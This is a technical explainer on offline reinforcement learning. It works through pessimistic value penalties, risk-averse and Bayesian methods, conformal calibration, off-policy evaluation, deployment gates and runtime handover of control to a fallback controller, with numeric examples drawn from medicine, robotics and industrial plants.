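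The algorithm picks the familiar treatment. If the rare one is best, the theorem bounds the loss at 8. A single gap in the data also raises the bound on a long path. If the best policy takes 100 steps with 10,000 records for each, the bound is 2 × 100 × 0.08 = 16. If one of those steps has only four records, the bound is about 24.

The estimate for one treatment is within two standard errors of the true value about 95 percent of the time. With 100 treatments and independent errors, the probability that all the estimates are that close is less than 1 percent. Raising it to 95 percent requires about 3.5 standard errors, so the designer should set c to 14 instead of 8.

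The theorem requires good coverage only along the best policy's path, whereas earlier theory often assumed that the data cover every state and action. The learned policy can therefore do better than the behaviour policy if the records contain enough of the right decisions. However, nobody knows the best policy in advance, so an operator can't check that coverage or calculate the bound. The proof also shows that, if the penalty is valid, the learned policy's penalised value is a lower limit on its true average return. An operator can calculate this limit, which is 9.92 for the familiar treatment.

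Jin and colleagues also prove that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can avoid this dependence on coverage in the worst case. Their algorithm matches that limit up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task. Because the limit concerns the worst case, another method may still do better on average over the environments a designer considers plausible.

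The penalty required by the proof can also be too large to use. Its multiplier is proportional to the number of features times the number of steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor. A task with 100 steps and 1,000 combinations of state and action, each with its own feature, has a multiplier of roughly 100,000, ignoring a constant as well. Bringing the penalty for one combination below 1 would take about ten billion records of that combination, even though the entire return is at most 100. Splitting the data into 100 equal parts, one for each step, lowers the multiplier, but the combination still needs about ten million records in each part, or about a billion in total. Practitioners choose much smaller multipliers, which the proof does not cover.

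The theorem assumes that the recorded outcomes come from the environment where the policy will run, and depend only on the recorded state and action. The recorded actions can be arbitrary. Unrecorded ice on the road violates this assumption. After a million fast trips, a penalty of 8/√n is 0.008, but the estimate of 7 is wrong by 12 because the true average return of always driving fast is −5. A gripper that has worn since the data was recorded also violates the assumption, because the old records no longer describe what the robot's actions do.

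### Why a neural ensemble does not automatically qualify

For linear problems, Jin and colleagues give a penalty that provably meets the condition:

Γ(s, a) = β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

The vector φ lists the features of the state and action, Λ summarises the features of all recorded cases, and β is the multiplier. The penalty is small when many records have similar features and large when φ points in a direction that the records don't cover. If each combination of state and action has its own feature, the formula reduces to β/√(n + 1). The proof extends to kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity.

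A neural ensemble replaces this formula with λσ, where σ is the disagreement among the critics. In the earlier dose example, suppose the true value does not change with the dose, so the critics' average is too high by 6. A λ of 2 covers this error when the critics' slopes differ, because σ is then about 3.3, but no λ is large enough when the slopes are the same, because σ is 0.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), who developed PBRL, come closest to closing this gap. They combine disagreement among critics with special training on out-of-distribution actions, and prove that the result is a valid penalty in linear problems. The proof does not directly apply to deep networks, because they learn their own features. A network may represent a strange crate as a familiar one, and then even the correct formula would give a small penalty.

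Held-out records can reveal some errors that exceed the penalty, and conformal methods use such errors to set λ. But those records contain only actions the behaviour policy took, while the theorem requires a valid penalty for every action the learned policy might prefer.

### Cautious behaviour policies and sets of plausible values

A pessimistic policy also depends on the risk attitude of the operator whose decisions were recorded. An operator who replaces machines early leaves no record of running a moderately worn one. If running machines longer would be better, the data don't cover the best policy's path, and a pessimistic policy will tend to keep replacing machines early. An operator who always runs machines until they fail leaves no record of replacing one that still works.

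Chenreddy and Delage built a benchmark around such risk-sensitive behaviour policies in 2026 and introduced a method called ERSAC (epistemic robust soft actor-critic). SAC-N uses the lowest estimate for each action, which in effect assumes that all actions have their lowest plausible values at the same time. ERSAC plans for the worst case within a set of plausible values. The set can be shaped like an ellipse to reflect how the errors for different actions are related.

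Suppose two actions each have an estimated value of 10 with an epistemic standard deviation of 4, and the set extends one standard deviation from the estimate. Either action alone has a worst-case value of 6. If the errors are independent, a policy that chooses each action half the time has a worst-case value of

10 − √(0.25 × 16 + 0.25 × 16) = 7.2

The policy gains 1.2 because both estimates are unlikely to be far too high at once. If the errors always move together, mixing leaves the value at 6. Taking the lowest estimate for each action gives 6 in both cases.

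In the earlier lunar lander test, ERSAC scored 97 and SAC-N scored 69. These scores are returns, which do not count crashes separately.

### Avoiding bad outcomes from either source

Methods that are pessimistic about missing data try not to penalise chance. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2023) proposed a simpler approach that penalises possible bad outcomes whether they come from missing data or chance. Its algorithm, 1R2R, starts from an ensemble of models that each predict a distribution of next states.

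At each simulated step, 1R2R samples several candidate next states from the ensemble, ranks them by the critic's value, and picks one at random from the lowest-ranked. With ten candidates and a CVaR level of 30 percent, it picks from the lowest three. The policy and critic train on these simulated steps, mixed with real records. When the models' predictions differ or cover a wide range of outcomes, the worst candidates are much worse than the average, so training lowers the estimated value of the action.

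If the errors and outcomes follow normal distributions and value changes linearly with the next state, the CVaR at 10 percent is

average − 1.75 × √(epistemic variance + aleatoric variance)

where the variances are those of the next state's value. Applied to the returns of the familiar and untried actions, with their variances of 0.5 + 16 and 45 + 4, this gives 2.9 and −1.3. The familiar action wins. But if its outcome variance were 60 instead of 16, its score would fall to −3.7 and the untried action would win, although nobody would know any more about it. Joint risk aversion keeps a policy near the data only where missing data contribute more to the variance than chance does. Rigter and colleagues suggest adjusting the aversion to each source separately as future work.

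Rigter and colleagues also apply the risk measure at every step, but evaluate their algorithm on the return of a whole episode. The two can differ greatly. Suppose an episode has 100 steps that each add independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Returns in the worst 10 percent of episodes average about 17.5 below the mean, because good and bad steps partly cancel. Applying CVaR at 10 percent to every step lowers the value by about 175. They acknowledge that the step-by-step measure can be too conservative and is hard to interpret.

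1R2R was tested on twelve D4RL datasets, scored by average return, and on several tasks with random outcomes, scored by average return over the worst 10 percent of runs. One task was to convert 100 units of a currency before a deadline while the exchange rate moved at random. Another was to choose doses of two HIV drugs for a simulated patient when the drugs' effectiveness varied from step to step. The table compares 1R2R with the same method without risk aversion, with RAMBO, and with CODAC, the method from *Conservative Offline Distributional Reinforcement Learning*.

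| Method | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R with CVaR | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| Without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, risk aversion doubled the score on the worst runs but lowered the average by about a fifth. In the HIV task, RAMBO, which ignores risk from chance, did almost as well as 1R2R on both measures. A version of 1R2R with a single model, which can account only for risk from chance, scored 61.3 on the worst currency runs, so the ensemble contributed little there. The ensemble mattered more on the three D4RL datasets produced by random policies, where training with a single model diverged on two.

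Rigter and colleagues also added random pushes to simulated walking and hopping robots. They say 1R2R did best in the worst 10 percent of runs on two of the three types of dataset, but their results contain exceptions. With strong pushes and data from a mediocre policy, the walking robot scored 19.4 with 1R2R and 48.2 with TD3+BC, a simple method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

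These tests measure only returns, not how often hazards occur. Returns partly reflect hazards, since a fall can end a robot's episode early and lower its return, and the HIV reward includes the drugs' side effects. But a policy could improve its worst returns without falling less often, for example by moving further before it falls. Rigter and colleagues also chose the simulation length and the level of risk aversion by running policies in the test environment, which an operator of a real system often cannot do.

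### Learning which environment holds

Bayesian adaptation trains the policy to maximise the average return over a set of plausible environments, without lowering the value of an action because of missing data. It also gives the policy a memory of its earlier actions and results, so a bad first result can change what the policy does next.

In the slot-machine experiment by Ni and colleagues, the dataset contains only arm A, which pays 0.5 on average. A policy has 100 pulls and earns about 50 if it stays with A. It could instead pull the unseen arm B ten times, keep it if at least six pulls pay, and otherwise go back to A. This earns about 100 × 0.8 = 80 if B pays 0.8 on average, and about 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.5 = 47 if B pays 0.2. These totals ignore the occasional wrong decision after ten pulls, which lowers either total by less than 1.

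Trying B therefore loses about 3 if B is worse and gains about 30 if it is better, so the trial is worthwhile on average if B has at least a one in ten chance of being better. A large enough penalty on disagreement rules out the trial whatever that chance is.

NEUBAY, an algorithm by Ni and colleagues (ICML 2026), applies this idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 models on the dataset and treats them as equally plausible environments. Each simulated episode starts from a recorded history and uses one randomly chosen model throughout. The policy has a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier steps, so the policy can learn to identify from the results which model is running.

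Without a penalty, overestimated values become a danger again. Ni and colleagues reduce it by simulating for longer. If updates run backwards through H simulated steps, the critic's estimate at the end is weighted by γᴴ in the value at the start. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, an overestimate of 50 adds only about 0.3 to the value 500 steps earlier.

Long simulations accumulate the models' errors, so NEUBAY ends a simulation when the models' predictions differ more than they do for any recorded state and action. Uncertainty still limits training, but by ending simulations rather than lowering the reward. Tightening the cutoff to the 90th percentile of differences on the recorded data reduced the average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter simulations relied more on the critic, and its overestimates of value returned.

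Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY achieved a higher average return than all earlier methods on seven, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. Its results depended on the data:

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

Good results on low-quality data fit the slot-machine example, since a policy has more to gain from new actions when the recorded ones are poor. But the share of good results was even higher for medium-quality data with moderate coverage. This may be because the models need some variety in the data to predict what new actions do. NEUBAY had a lower average than the best conservative method in all four groups of tasks. The difference was small on the D4RL walking and running tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and large in mazes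 (28.8 against 64.9).

The average scores also don't show how much results vary between training runs. On random data from the Hopper robot, six runs had an average score of 24.5 and a standard deviation of 28.5. An operator deploys the policy from one run, which may score far below the average.

Memory helped less in the walking and running tasks than the theory might suggest. When Ni and colleagues removed it from NEUBAY, the average score on the D4RL versions of these tasks fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the average on a similar benchmark with narrower data rose from 64.7 to 66.8. Removing memory had a much larger effect in the four mazes where NEUBAY had some success, lowering the average score from 43.2 to 1.3. Much of NEUBAY's performance in the walking and running tasks therefore came from good models and long simulations, and only some from learning during use.

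As with 1R2R, the tests measured returns rather than hazards, and Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running policies in the test environment itself. That environment is simulated, so a robot that falls loses only the rest of the episode.

### When a trial can do lasting harm

Suppose that each pull of arm B also carries a 1 percent chance of losing 500. Ten trial pulls now lose 50 on average, as much as arm A pays in 100 pulls. In the table, the policy tries B ten times, keeps it only if it pays well, and abandons it for good after the first large loss.

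| | B usually pays 0.8 | B usually pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 50 | 50 |
| Try B, no risk of a large loss | about 80 | about 47 |
| Try B, 1% risk of a large loss | about −248 | about −1 |

The policy does worst when B usually pays well. Ten pulls of B pass without a large loss 90 percent of the time, and the policy then keeps pulling B because it has paid well. Over 100 pulls, the policy has a 63 percent chance of suffering the loss. Learning from that loss limits the damage to 500 but cannot undo it. If the loss represents a destroyed robot, the policy has no pulls left to apply what it learned.

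A Bayesian policy would avoid B if its set of plausible environments included the danger. If B is equally likely to pay 0.8 or 0.2, A is the better choice once the chance that the danger exists exceeds about 7 percent. But nothing in the data would lead models trained only on pulls of A to predict a loss of 500. The designer has to add that possibility from other knowledge, and the right decision depends on how likely the designer thinks it is.

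The problem grows with the number of deployments, because NEUBAY's memory covers a single episode and its network does not change during use. If 1,000 robots each try B ten times, they make 10,000 risky pulls and incur about 100 large losses, unless someone passes on what the first robots learned. Even if B carried no risk of a large loss, each robot would lose some reward relearning that B is worse.

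A defender of adaptation can reply that the familiar action may be the harmful one, as when the recorded medical treatment is the one that needs replacing. Suppose arm A carries the 1 percent risk of losing 500, and the records show this clearly. Always pulling A then yields an average of 50 − 500 = −450. If B is harmless and yields 0.2 per pull, switching to it at once would yield 20. A policy chosen for the worst possible outcome of every unrecorded action would stay with A, because the worst case for B is a loss of 500 on every pull. Pessimism can therefore keep a bad behaviour policy in place, and more records from the same policy would not help.

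A defender of pessimism can accept this and still point out that a trial requires the system to survive its mistakes and observe them early enough to change course. A policy that adjusts a drug every hour cannot learn from a complication that appears a month after the patient has left, or from an injury that the reward does not measure. When these requirements aren't met, a supervised trial or an outside source of data is a better way to learn about the missing action than a deployed policy.

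Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical. In their experiments, the effect of a penalty depended on the task. On the D4RL walking and running tasks, a mild penalty left the average score at about 80, and the strongest one lowered it to 57.4. A well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one Hopper dataset, but in the mazes even the mildest penalty reduced the average from 43.2 to 5.0. A designer can also allow trials only among actions whose worst outcome is reversible, and penalise or forbid the others. Someone who knows the equipment or the patients has to decide which actions qualify, because records of one action don't show the dangers of another.

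## Testing the uncertainty signal before deployment

A low uncertainty signal can mean that the records support an action, or that several networks make the same error about it. Before the policy is deployed, an operator can investigate which by hiding records with known outcomes and checking how the signal changes.

### Checking the signal against known answers

Suppose a hospital's records contain doses from 0 to 4 grams. The operator deletes every record with a dose above 3 grams, retrains the system, and computes the uncertainty signal for the deleted records and for ordinary held-out ones. The operator then estimates the probability that a randomly chosen deleted record has a higher signal than a randomly chosen ordinary one. If this probability is close to 1, the signal responds to missing data. If it is close to 0.5, the signal has failed, because it doesn't distinguish unrecorded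 doses from recorded ones. The deleted records must be absent from every stage of training, including any pretraining of the network's features.

One deletion isn't enough, because signals fail in different places. Deleting doses between 1.5 and 2.5 grams tests a gap in the middle of the data. Deleting high doses only for patients with kidney disease tests whether the signal responds to the combination of state and action. The operator can also delete the states that a well-recorded action leads to. The signal for that action should also rise, since the action's value now depends on extrapolation. However, critics with a shared training target may still give similar values for it.

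The signal should also increase with the size of the gap. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* tested this by disturbing the states, actions and transitions of simulated tasks by increasing amounts. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty rises with the severity of the disturbance while the reward stays high. A hospital can run a similar test by deleting doses above 3.5 grams, then above 3, then above 2, and checking that the signal at 4 grams rises each time.

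A low signal in a deleted region is acceptable if the predictions there are right, so the operator should also check whether high signals go with large errors. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did this for models of the simulated Hopper robot, where the true error is known. The plain variance of the ensemble's predictions followed the true error most closely. Uncertainty in the study was also more closely related to the model's error than to how far the inputs were from the training data.

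Outside a simulator, the operator has only recorded outcomes, which vary partly by chance. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 4 and the critic's estimate is wrong by 1, the squared errors for single records average 17, compared with 16 for a perfect estimate. Averaging the outcomes of 400 similar records reduces the standard error to 0.2, which makes an error of 1 easy to detect. The operator can repeat this for many groups of similar records and compare each group's error with its uncertainty signal. The most dangerous failure is a group with a low signal and a large error, which a good overall correlation between the two can hide. Because recorded returns also reflect the behaviour policy's later decisions, this comparison needs a separate critic trained to predict that policy's return.

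The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) describes a related test for errors that all the critics share. The test fits values backwards from the last step and compares each held-out estimate with the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Differences that are large at every step suggest that the chosen type of model can't represent the values. Differences that grow towards the earlier steps suggest that it can't represent the results of repeated Bellman updates. The test squares each difference before averaging, so it also penalises random variation in rewards and next states. Averaging the signed differences over similar records avoids this.

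An epistemic signal also has to stay low where conditions are familiar but noisy. Suppose the records contain 10,000 uses of a common dose and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 4, so the standard error of the average is 0.04. The operator adds artificial noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the recorded outcomes and retrains. This raises the standard deviation of the outcomes to 6.4, but the standard error to only 0.064. The epistemic signal may rise slightly, but if it rises by one or two points, it is measuring the randomness in the outcomes.

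Finally, the operator should repeat these checks with new training seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting weights and the order of its data. If a record is among the most uncertain 5 percent in one run and in the lower half in another, the signal reflects the training run more than the data. Five passes in a row are weak evidence of reliability, since at the 95 percent confidence level they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 percent. The networks the operator intends to deploy must also pass the checks that don't require retraining.

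### Conformal calibration

A signal that ranks cases correctly may still have the wrong scale. Conformal calibration uses held-out errors to turn it into a range with a known error rate:

1. Set aside records that no part of training uses.
2. Give each record a score that is large when the prediction is bad, such as the absolute error divided by the signal σ.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
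4. Choose an error target α and take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
5. For a new case with prediction m, report the range from m − qσ to m + qσ.

With 199 held-out scores and a 5 percent error target, q is the 190th smallest score, because 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190. If q is 2.6, a prediction of 12 with a signal of 1.5 gets a range of 12 ± 2.6 × 1.5, or 8.1 to 15.9.

This reasoning assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed. If the new case is like the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 190th smallest held-out score only if it lands in one of the top ten places, and the probability of that is 10/200, or 5 percent. This target requires at least 19 held-out scores, because with fewer the required position lies beyond the largest score.

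The 5 percent error rate is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. Across calibration sets of 199 independent scores, the actual error rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The error rate can also vary greatly between groups. If nine in ten patients have a common condition and the range misses 1 percent of their outcomes, it can miss 41 percent of the other patients' outcomes and still miss only 5 percent overall.

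### When the new policy changes the cases

The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the held-out scores and the new score is equally likely. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this informally as a distribution that stays the same across deployment environments and over time. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy the condition. It fails if the held-out scores come from 199 consecutive measurements of one patient and the new score comes from a different patient.

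A new policy can break exchangeability even if the hospital and its patients stay the same. Suppose its decisions lead half the patients, instead of one in ten, into the rarer condition. The error rate rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 41 = 21 percent, although the critic, the signal and the threshold are unchanged. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) notes that this problem recurs with every policy update, because each new policy produces trajectories from a different distribution. According to *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), violations of exchangeability are common, and ignoring them can produce ranges that miss their target error rate.

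Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change by giving more weight to the held-out cases that will become more common. In the example, each case of the rarer condition gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each other case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate in practice, especially when each case has many variables. If the new policy reaches states that the records don't contain, there are no held-out cases of those states to give more weight to.

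*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* widens the safety margin according to how much the policy has changed, then recalibrates with data from the new policy. This suits a series of small updates where each policy is safe enough to run, but is less suitable for replacing a physician's decisions with an offline policy in one step.

### Using calibration to scale pessimism

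*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration during training to decide how pessimistic to be in each state. It extends IQL, an offline algorithm that estimates the value of a state using only recorded actions. A setting τ controls how much weight the better actions get. At τ = 0.5, the estimate is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same τ in every state, while UNIQ lowers it where the uncertainty signal is high.

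UNIQ sets aside 20 percent of the recorded transitions. For each one, it computes the absolute difference between V(s), the estimated value of the state, and r + γV(s′). The conformal threshold for these differences, with a 10 percent error target, is q. The uncertainty signal is u = σ/q, where σ is the disagreement among three value networks. With the settings used for most datasets, τ is 0.89 when u is 0.2, 0.70 when u is 1, and 0.50 when u is 2.

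Dividing by q makes the signal comparable between tasks with different reward scales, but doesn't extend the conformal guarantee to σ. The guarantee limits how often a new transition's difference exceeds q, but it doesn't limit the critics' error in a state without data. Upadhyay therefore describes q as a global scale factor, not a guarantee for each state.

The differences also include randomness in outcomes. If this randomness raises q from 4 to 16, then for a state with a disagreement of 4, u falls from 1 to 0.25 and τ rises from 0.70 to 0.89. The method becomes less cautious in that state even though the dataset has no new records.

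On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2 and beat IQL, which averaged 81.6, on every dataset. EDAC averaged 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needs about ten times as much memory. The contribution of calibration is less clear. Upadhyay reports that removing it lowered the score on one Hopper dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but the version without calibration also had a stronger penalty on disagreement. With that stronger penalty, the calibrated version scored 13.7. Across four datasets at that penalty, calibration raised the average slightly, from 45.2 to 48.0, but each average comes from one training run per dataset.

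The full method's score of 59.3 in that comparison is also far below its 101.6 in the main results for the same Hopper dataset. The 59.3 comes from seed 0 alone, while the 101.6 is an average over seeds 0, 1 and 2. If seed 0 scored 59.3 both times, the other two runs would have to average about 123, which is higher than any score in the main results. Some difference between the experiments besides the seeds probably explains the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence about the method in the main results.

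### Estimating the new policy's average return

A calibrated signal doesn't show whether the new policy is better than the old one. Off-policy evaluation uses data from another policy to estimate how a new policy would perform.

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. It divides the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, then multiplies these ratios along the trajectory. If physicians chose treatment B at random for one patient in five, and the new policy gives B to everyone, patients who received B get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and the others get 0.

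With 100 patients, 20 are expected to have received B, but chance may make it 15. If those who received B had an average return of 8, the estimates are:

| Method | 20 received B | 15 received B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 8 | 6 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 8 | 8 |
| Doubly robust, with a model that predicts 9 | 8 | 8.25 |

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients. This adds some bias that disappears as the data grow, but usually makes the estimate vary less. The doubly robust method starts from a model's prediction and adds the weighted average of the model's errors. For 15 patients, that gives 9 + 0.15 × 5 × (8 − 9) = 8.25. Yu and Huang (2023) note in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that the weights then multiply only the model's errors, which are smaller than the returns if the model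 is good.

A common 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes intervals based on a learned model of the environment or on a critic. These avoid the large weights, but they depend on the kind of estimate the operator is trying to check. *PERRY* (2025) adds artificial trajectories from a model and uses importance sampling to correct the model's errors. Its intervals reach their stated confidence level even if the model is wrong, but this is proven only in the limit of unlimited data.

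### How the evidence runs out

Suppose the logged policy chose between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the new policy always picks one fixed action in each state. The probability that a logged trajectory matches the new policy at every step is

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. Among 10,000 trajectories, the expected number of complete matches is 0.01.

If the new policy's return is always 10, importance sampling that weights whole trajectories still gives an estimate of 0 about 99 percent of the time. Every weight is then zero, so the usual confidence interval runs from 0 to 0, which looks like perfect certainty. If one logged trajectory matches the new policy's actions, its weight is about a million and the estimate is about 1,049. The method is unbiased because its estimates average 10, but no single estimate is useful.

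*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls this growth in variance the curse of horizon. The variance can even be too large to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate it from 100,000 simulated episodes, which gave a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32. The true variance cannot be lower for 64 steps, but the estimate was, because nearly all of the variance comes from trajectories too rare to appear in the sample. A narrow confidence interval can therefore mean that the sample is missing these trajectories.

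*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) argues that evaluating a fixed policy from random data shouldn't be this hard. The 10,000 trajectories contain 200,000 decisions, about half of which match the new policy. If the recorded state contains everything that influences what happens next, a method can combine matching decisions from different trajectories. It then only has to weight each state by how much more often it occurs under the new policy than in the data. This works well with a few dozen well-recorded states. It fails if the new policy visits states missing from the data, and it can be biased if the records omit a relevant variable, such as the ice in the driving example.

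### A good average and a bad decision

Even a valid confidence interval for the average return doesn't show how much returns vary between patients. Suppose the new policy generates 10,000 trajectories, one per patient, and their returns have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 9.92 to 10.08. If the returns are normally distributed, 95 percent of patients have returns between about 2 and 18. More records would narrow only the interval for the average. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) constructs intervals for the return from a given state, which are closer to what a physician treating a patient needs. When the data come from another policy, the error rate of these intervals depends on estimated weights.

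A policy's average return can also improve even when some of its decisions are poorly supported. If the new policy gives one patient in 100 an untried dose that lowers the return by 20, the average falls by only 0.2, which improvements for other patients could easily outweigh. Off-policy evaluation therefore can't replace an uncertainty signal for each decision. It is still needed, because the signal can be low for every action of a policy that is reliably worse than the physicians.

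### Gates before deployment

Steier combines such evidence into two deployment gates, which are rules for deciding whether a policy may go into use. The coverage gate checks whether the dataset supports the policy. A classifier learns to distinguish recorded states and actions from those that the new policy produces in a learned model of the environment. Its predictions give a weight w for each record, which is higher if the new policy would visit that situation more often. The effective sample size at each step is

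(Σw)² / Σw²

For the earlier example with 20 weights of 5 and 80 weights of 0, this is 100²/500 = 20.

The gate passes a policy if the effective sample size is at least 200 at every step, the 99th percentile of the weights is at most 30, and a measure of how poorly the data cover the features is at most 0.5 for 95 percent of records. Steier presents these thresholds as practical defaults, not theoretical limits. The procedure also caps large weights, so the 99th-percentile test can never fail if an operator sets the cap at 30 or lower.

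In Steier's worked example, a policy for a small grid world fails the gate with an effective sample size of 74, despite 5,000 recorded episodes of random behaviour. After 200 more episodes in the regions with little data, the effective sample size rises to 312 and the policy passes. The extra episodes come from running the rejected policy with some random actions added. This is harmless in a grid world, but in a hospital it would amount to deploying the policy that the gate was supposed to block.

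The second gate uses a policy certificate, a number U computed from the data. With high probability, the policy's average return is at most U below that of the best possible policy. The operator deploys the policy only if U is below a chosen tolerance. In the grid world, U is 0.12 and the tolerance is 0.15, so the policy passes this gate.

Certificates come from online learning, where further data can rule out better alternatives. With a fixed dataset, an untried action can keep U large. Suppose a familiar treatment is guaranteed to return at least 9.92 on average, and an untried one might return up to 20. A valid U must then be at least 10.08, even if the familiar treatment is excellent, unless other knowledge rules out the untried one. An operator who wants to improve on current practice can instead compare the guaranteed 9.92 with the current average. Steier recommends a similar comparison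 using off-policy evaluation. Neither comparison limits injuries that the reward doesn't measure.

### Certifying a policy in a simulator

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) defines failure directly and applies conformal calibration to whole policies. The operator writes a deployment contract that specifies how often conditions such as sensor noise, delay and drift will occur. A simulator runs the policy under these conditions and scores safety violations, the worst outcomes and recovery time. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5 percent of conditions drawn from the contract.

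Testing every condition would take too many simulations, so DEPLOY-RL concentrates on conditions near the boundary between success and failure, especially those likely under the contract. A neural network, the certifier, uses the results to predict a risk p between 0 and 1. Another 500 policies, each already labeled safe or unsafe, provide calibration scores, which are 0 for a safe policy and 1 − p for an unsafe one. With a 10 percent error target, q is the 451st smallest score. The rule approves a new policy if p + q is at most 0.05 and rejects it if p is above 0.05. Otherwise it abstains, and a conventional controller remains in use.

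This formula requires a very decisive certifier. The rule can approve a policy only if q is at most 0.05, so at most 49 of the 500 calibration policies can be both unsafe and assigned a predicted risk below 0.95. A certifier that correctly predicted a 20 percent failure rate for an unsafe policy would give it a score of 0.8. If 50 or more unsafe calibration policies received that score, the rule would approve nothing.

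The rule guarantees that, on average, at most 10 percent of all candidate policies will be both approved and unsafe. If it approves 20 of 100 candidates and 10 of those are unsafe, it meets this guarantee even though half of the approved policies are unsafe. The guarantee also requires the candidates to be exchangeable with the calibration policies. An operator who trains many policies and submits only the one with the highest estimated return may violate that condition.

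Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. They adjusted every method to reach a definite decision in 85 percent of cases, then compared false approval rates, the share of approved policies that fail. They reported a rate of 4.8 percent for DEPLOY-RL and 8.2 to 14.2 percent for the baselines. Their detailed results also include a baseline with 7.2 percent, so DEPLOY-RL's lead over the closest baseline is smaller than that range suggests.

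These guarantees hold only relative to a simulator, because the labels "safe" and "unsafe" come from simulated runs. In the main experiment, 4.4 percent of approvals were false. The rate rose to 7.2 percent when conditions differed from the contract by 10 percent, and to 19.4 percent when they differed by 30 percent. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4 percent to 9.2 percent, but it requires data from the changed conditions. If the operator builds the simulator from the same records used to train the policy, both lack the same information, and the policy may pass by exploiting an action that neither the records nor the simulator describes correctly.

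Jang and colleagues recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it proposes actions while the existing controller acts. Shadow mode shows how often the uncertainty signal would be high under current conditions. But the existing controller determines which states occur, so states that only the new policy would reach remain untested until the new policy takes control.

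## Using the signal during operation to hand over control

Once the new policy is in control, the system can keep computing the uncertainty signal at every decision and let a fallback controller act when the signal is too high. The fallback may be an older program, a simple rule or a person. How much harm this prevents depends on the signal, how soon the handover happens and what the fallback does.

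### The handover loop

At each decision, the system goes through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action for the current state.
2. The system computes the uncertainty signal for that state and action.
3. It combines the new reading with recent ones, because a single high reading may be noise.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, the fallback chooses the action instead.
5. While the fallback is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions, and it regains control when the signal for them has stayed low for long enough.

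One way to combine readings is the cumulative sum, a method from 1954 that Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark. It keeps a running score g and updates it with each new reading e:

g ← max(0, g + e − ν − k)

Here ν is the average reading in normal operation and k is a small allowance. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5 and the alarm threshold is 5. If a robot's gripper wears out and the readings rise to 3, the score grows by 1.5 per step and passes the threshold at the fourth step. A single reading of 5 raises the score only to 3.5, and seven normal readings bring it back to 0. The method therefore suits lasting changes better than brief ones.

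A simpler rule is to hand over control only after several high readings in a row. If 4 percent of normal readings are too high and the readings are independent, three in a row will all be too high about once in 16,000 times. Successive readings are usually similar, so the real reduction in false alarms is smaller. Waiting for two further readings delays the handover by 0.12 seconds in a video call that updates its bitrate every 60 milliseconds, but by two hours for a policy that adjusts a drug every hour.

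Smoothing also gives up the major advantage of being able to compute an epistemic signal before acting. If a handover requires three high readings, the policy carries out two poorly supported actions first. This hardly matters when the policy is choosing a bitrate, but a single poorly supported dose may harm a patient. An operator can use two thresholds, so that a very high reading blocks the action immediately and a moderately high one triggers a handover only if it persists.

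Using the same threshold to hand control to the fallback and to return it to the policy can make control switch rapidly between them. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the signal in a video call moves between 0.39 and 0.41. Without smoothing, control can switch 16 times a second. If the policy sets a bitrate of 3 megabits per second and the fallback sets 1, the video encoder's target jumps between the two, which neither controller would have caused alone. In mechanical systems, fast switching between two controllers can cause instability even if each is stable by itself.

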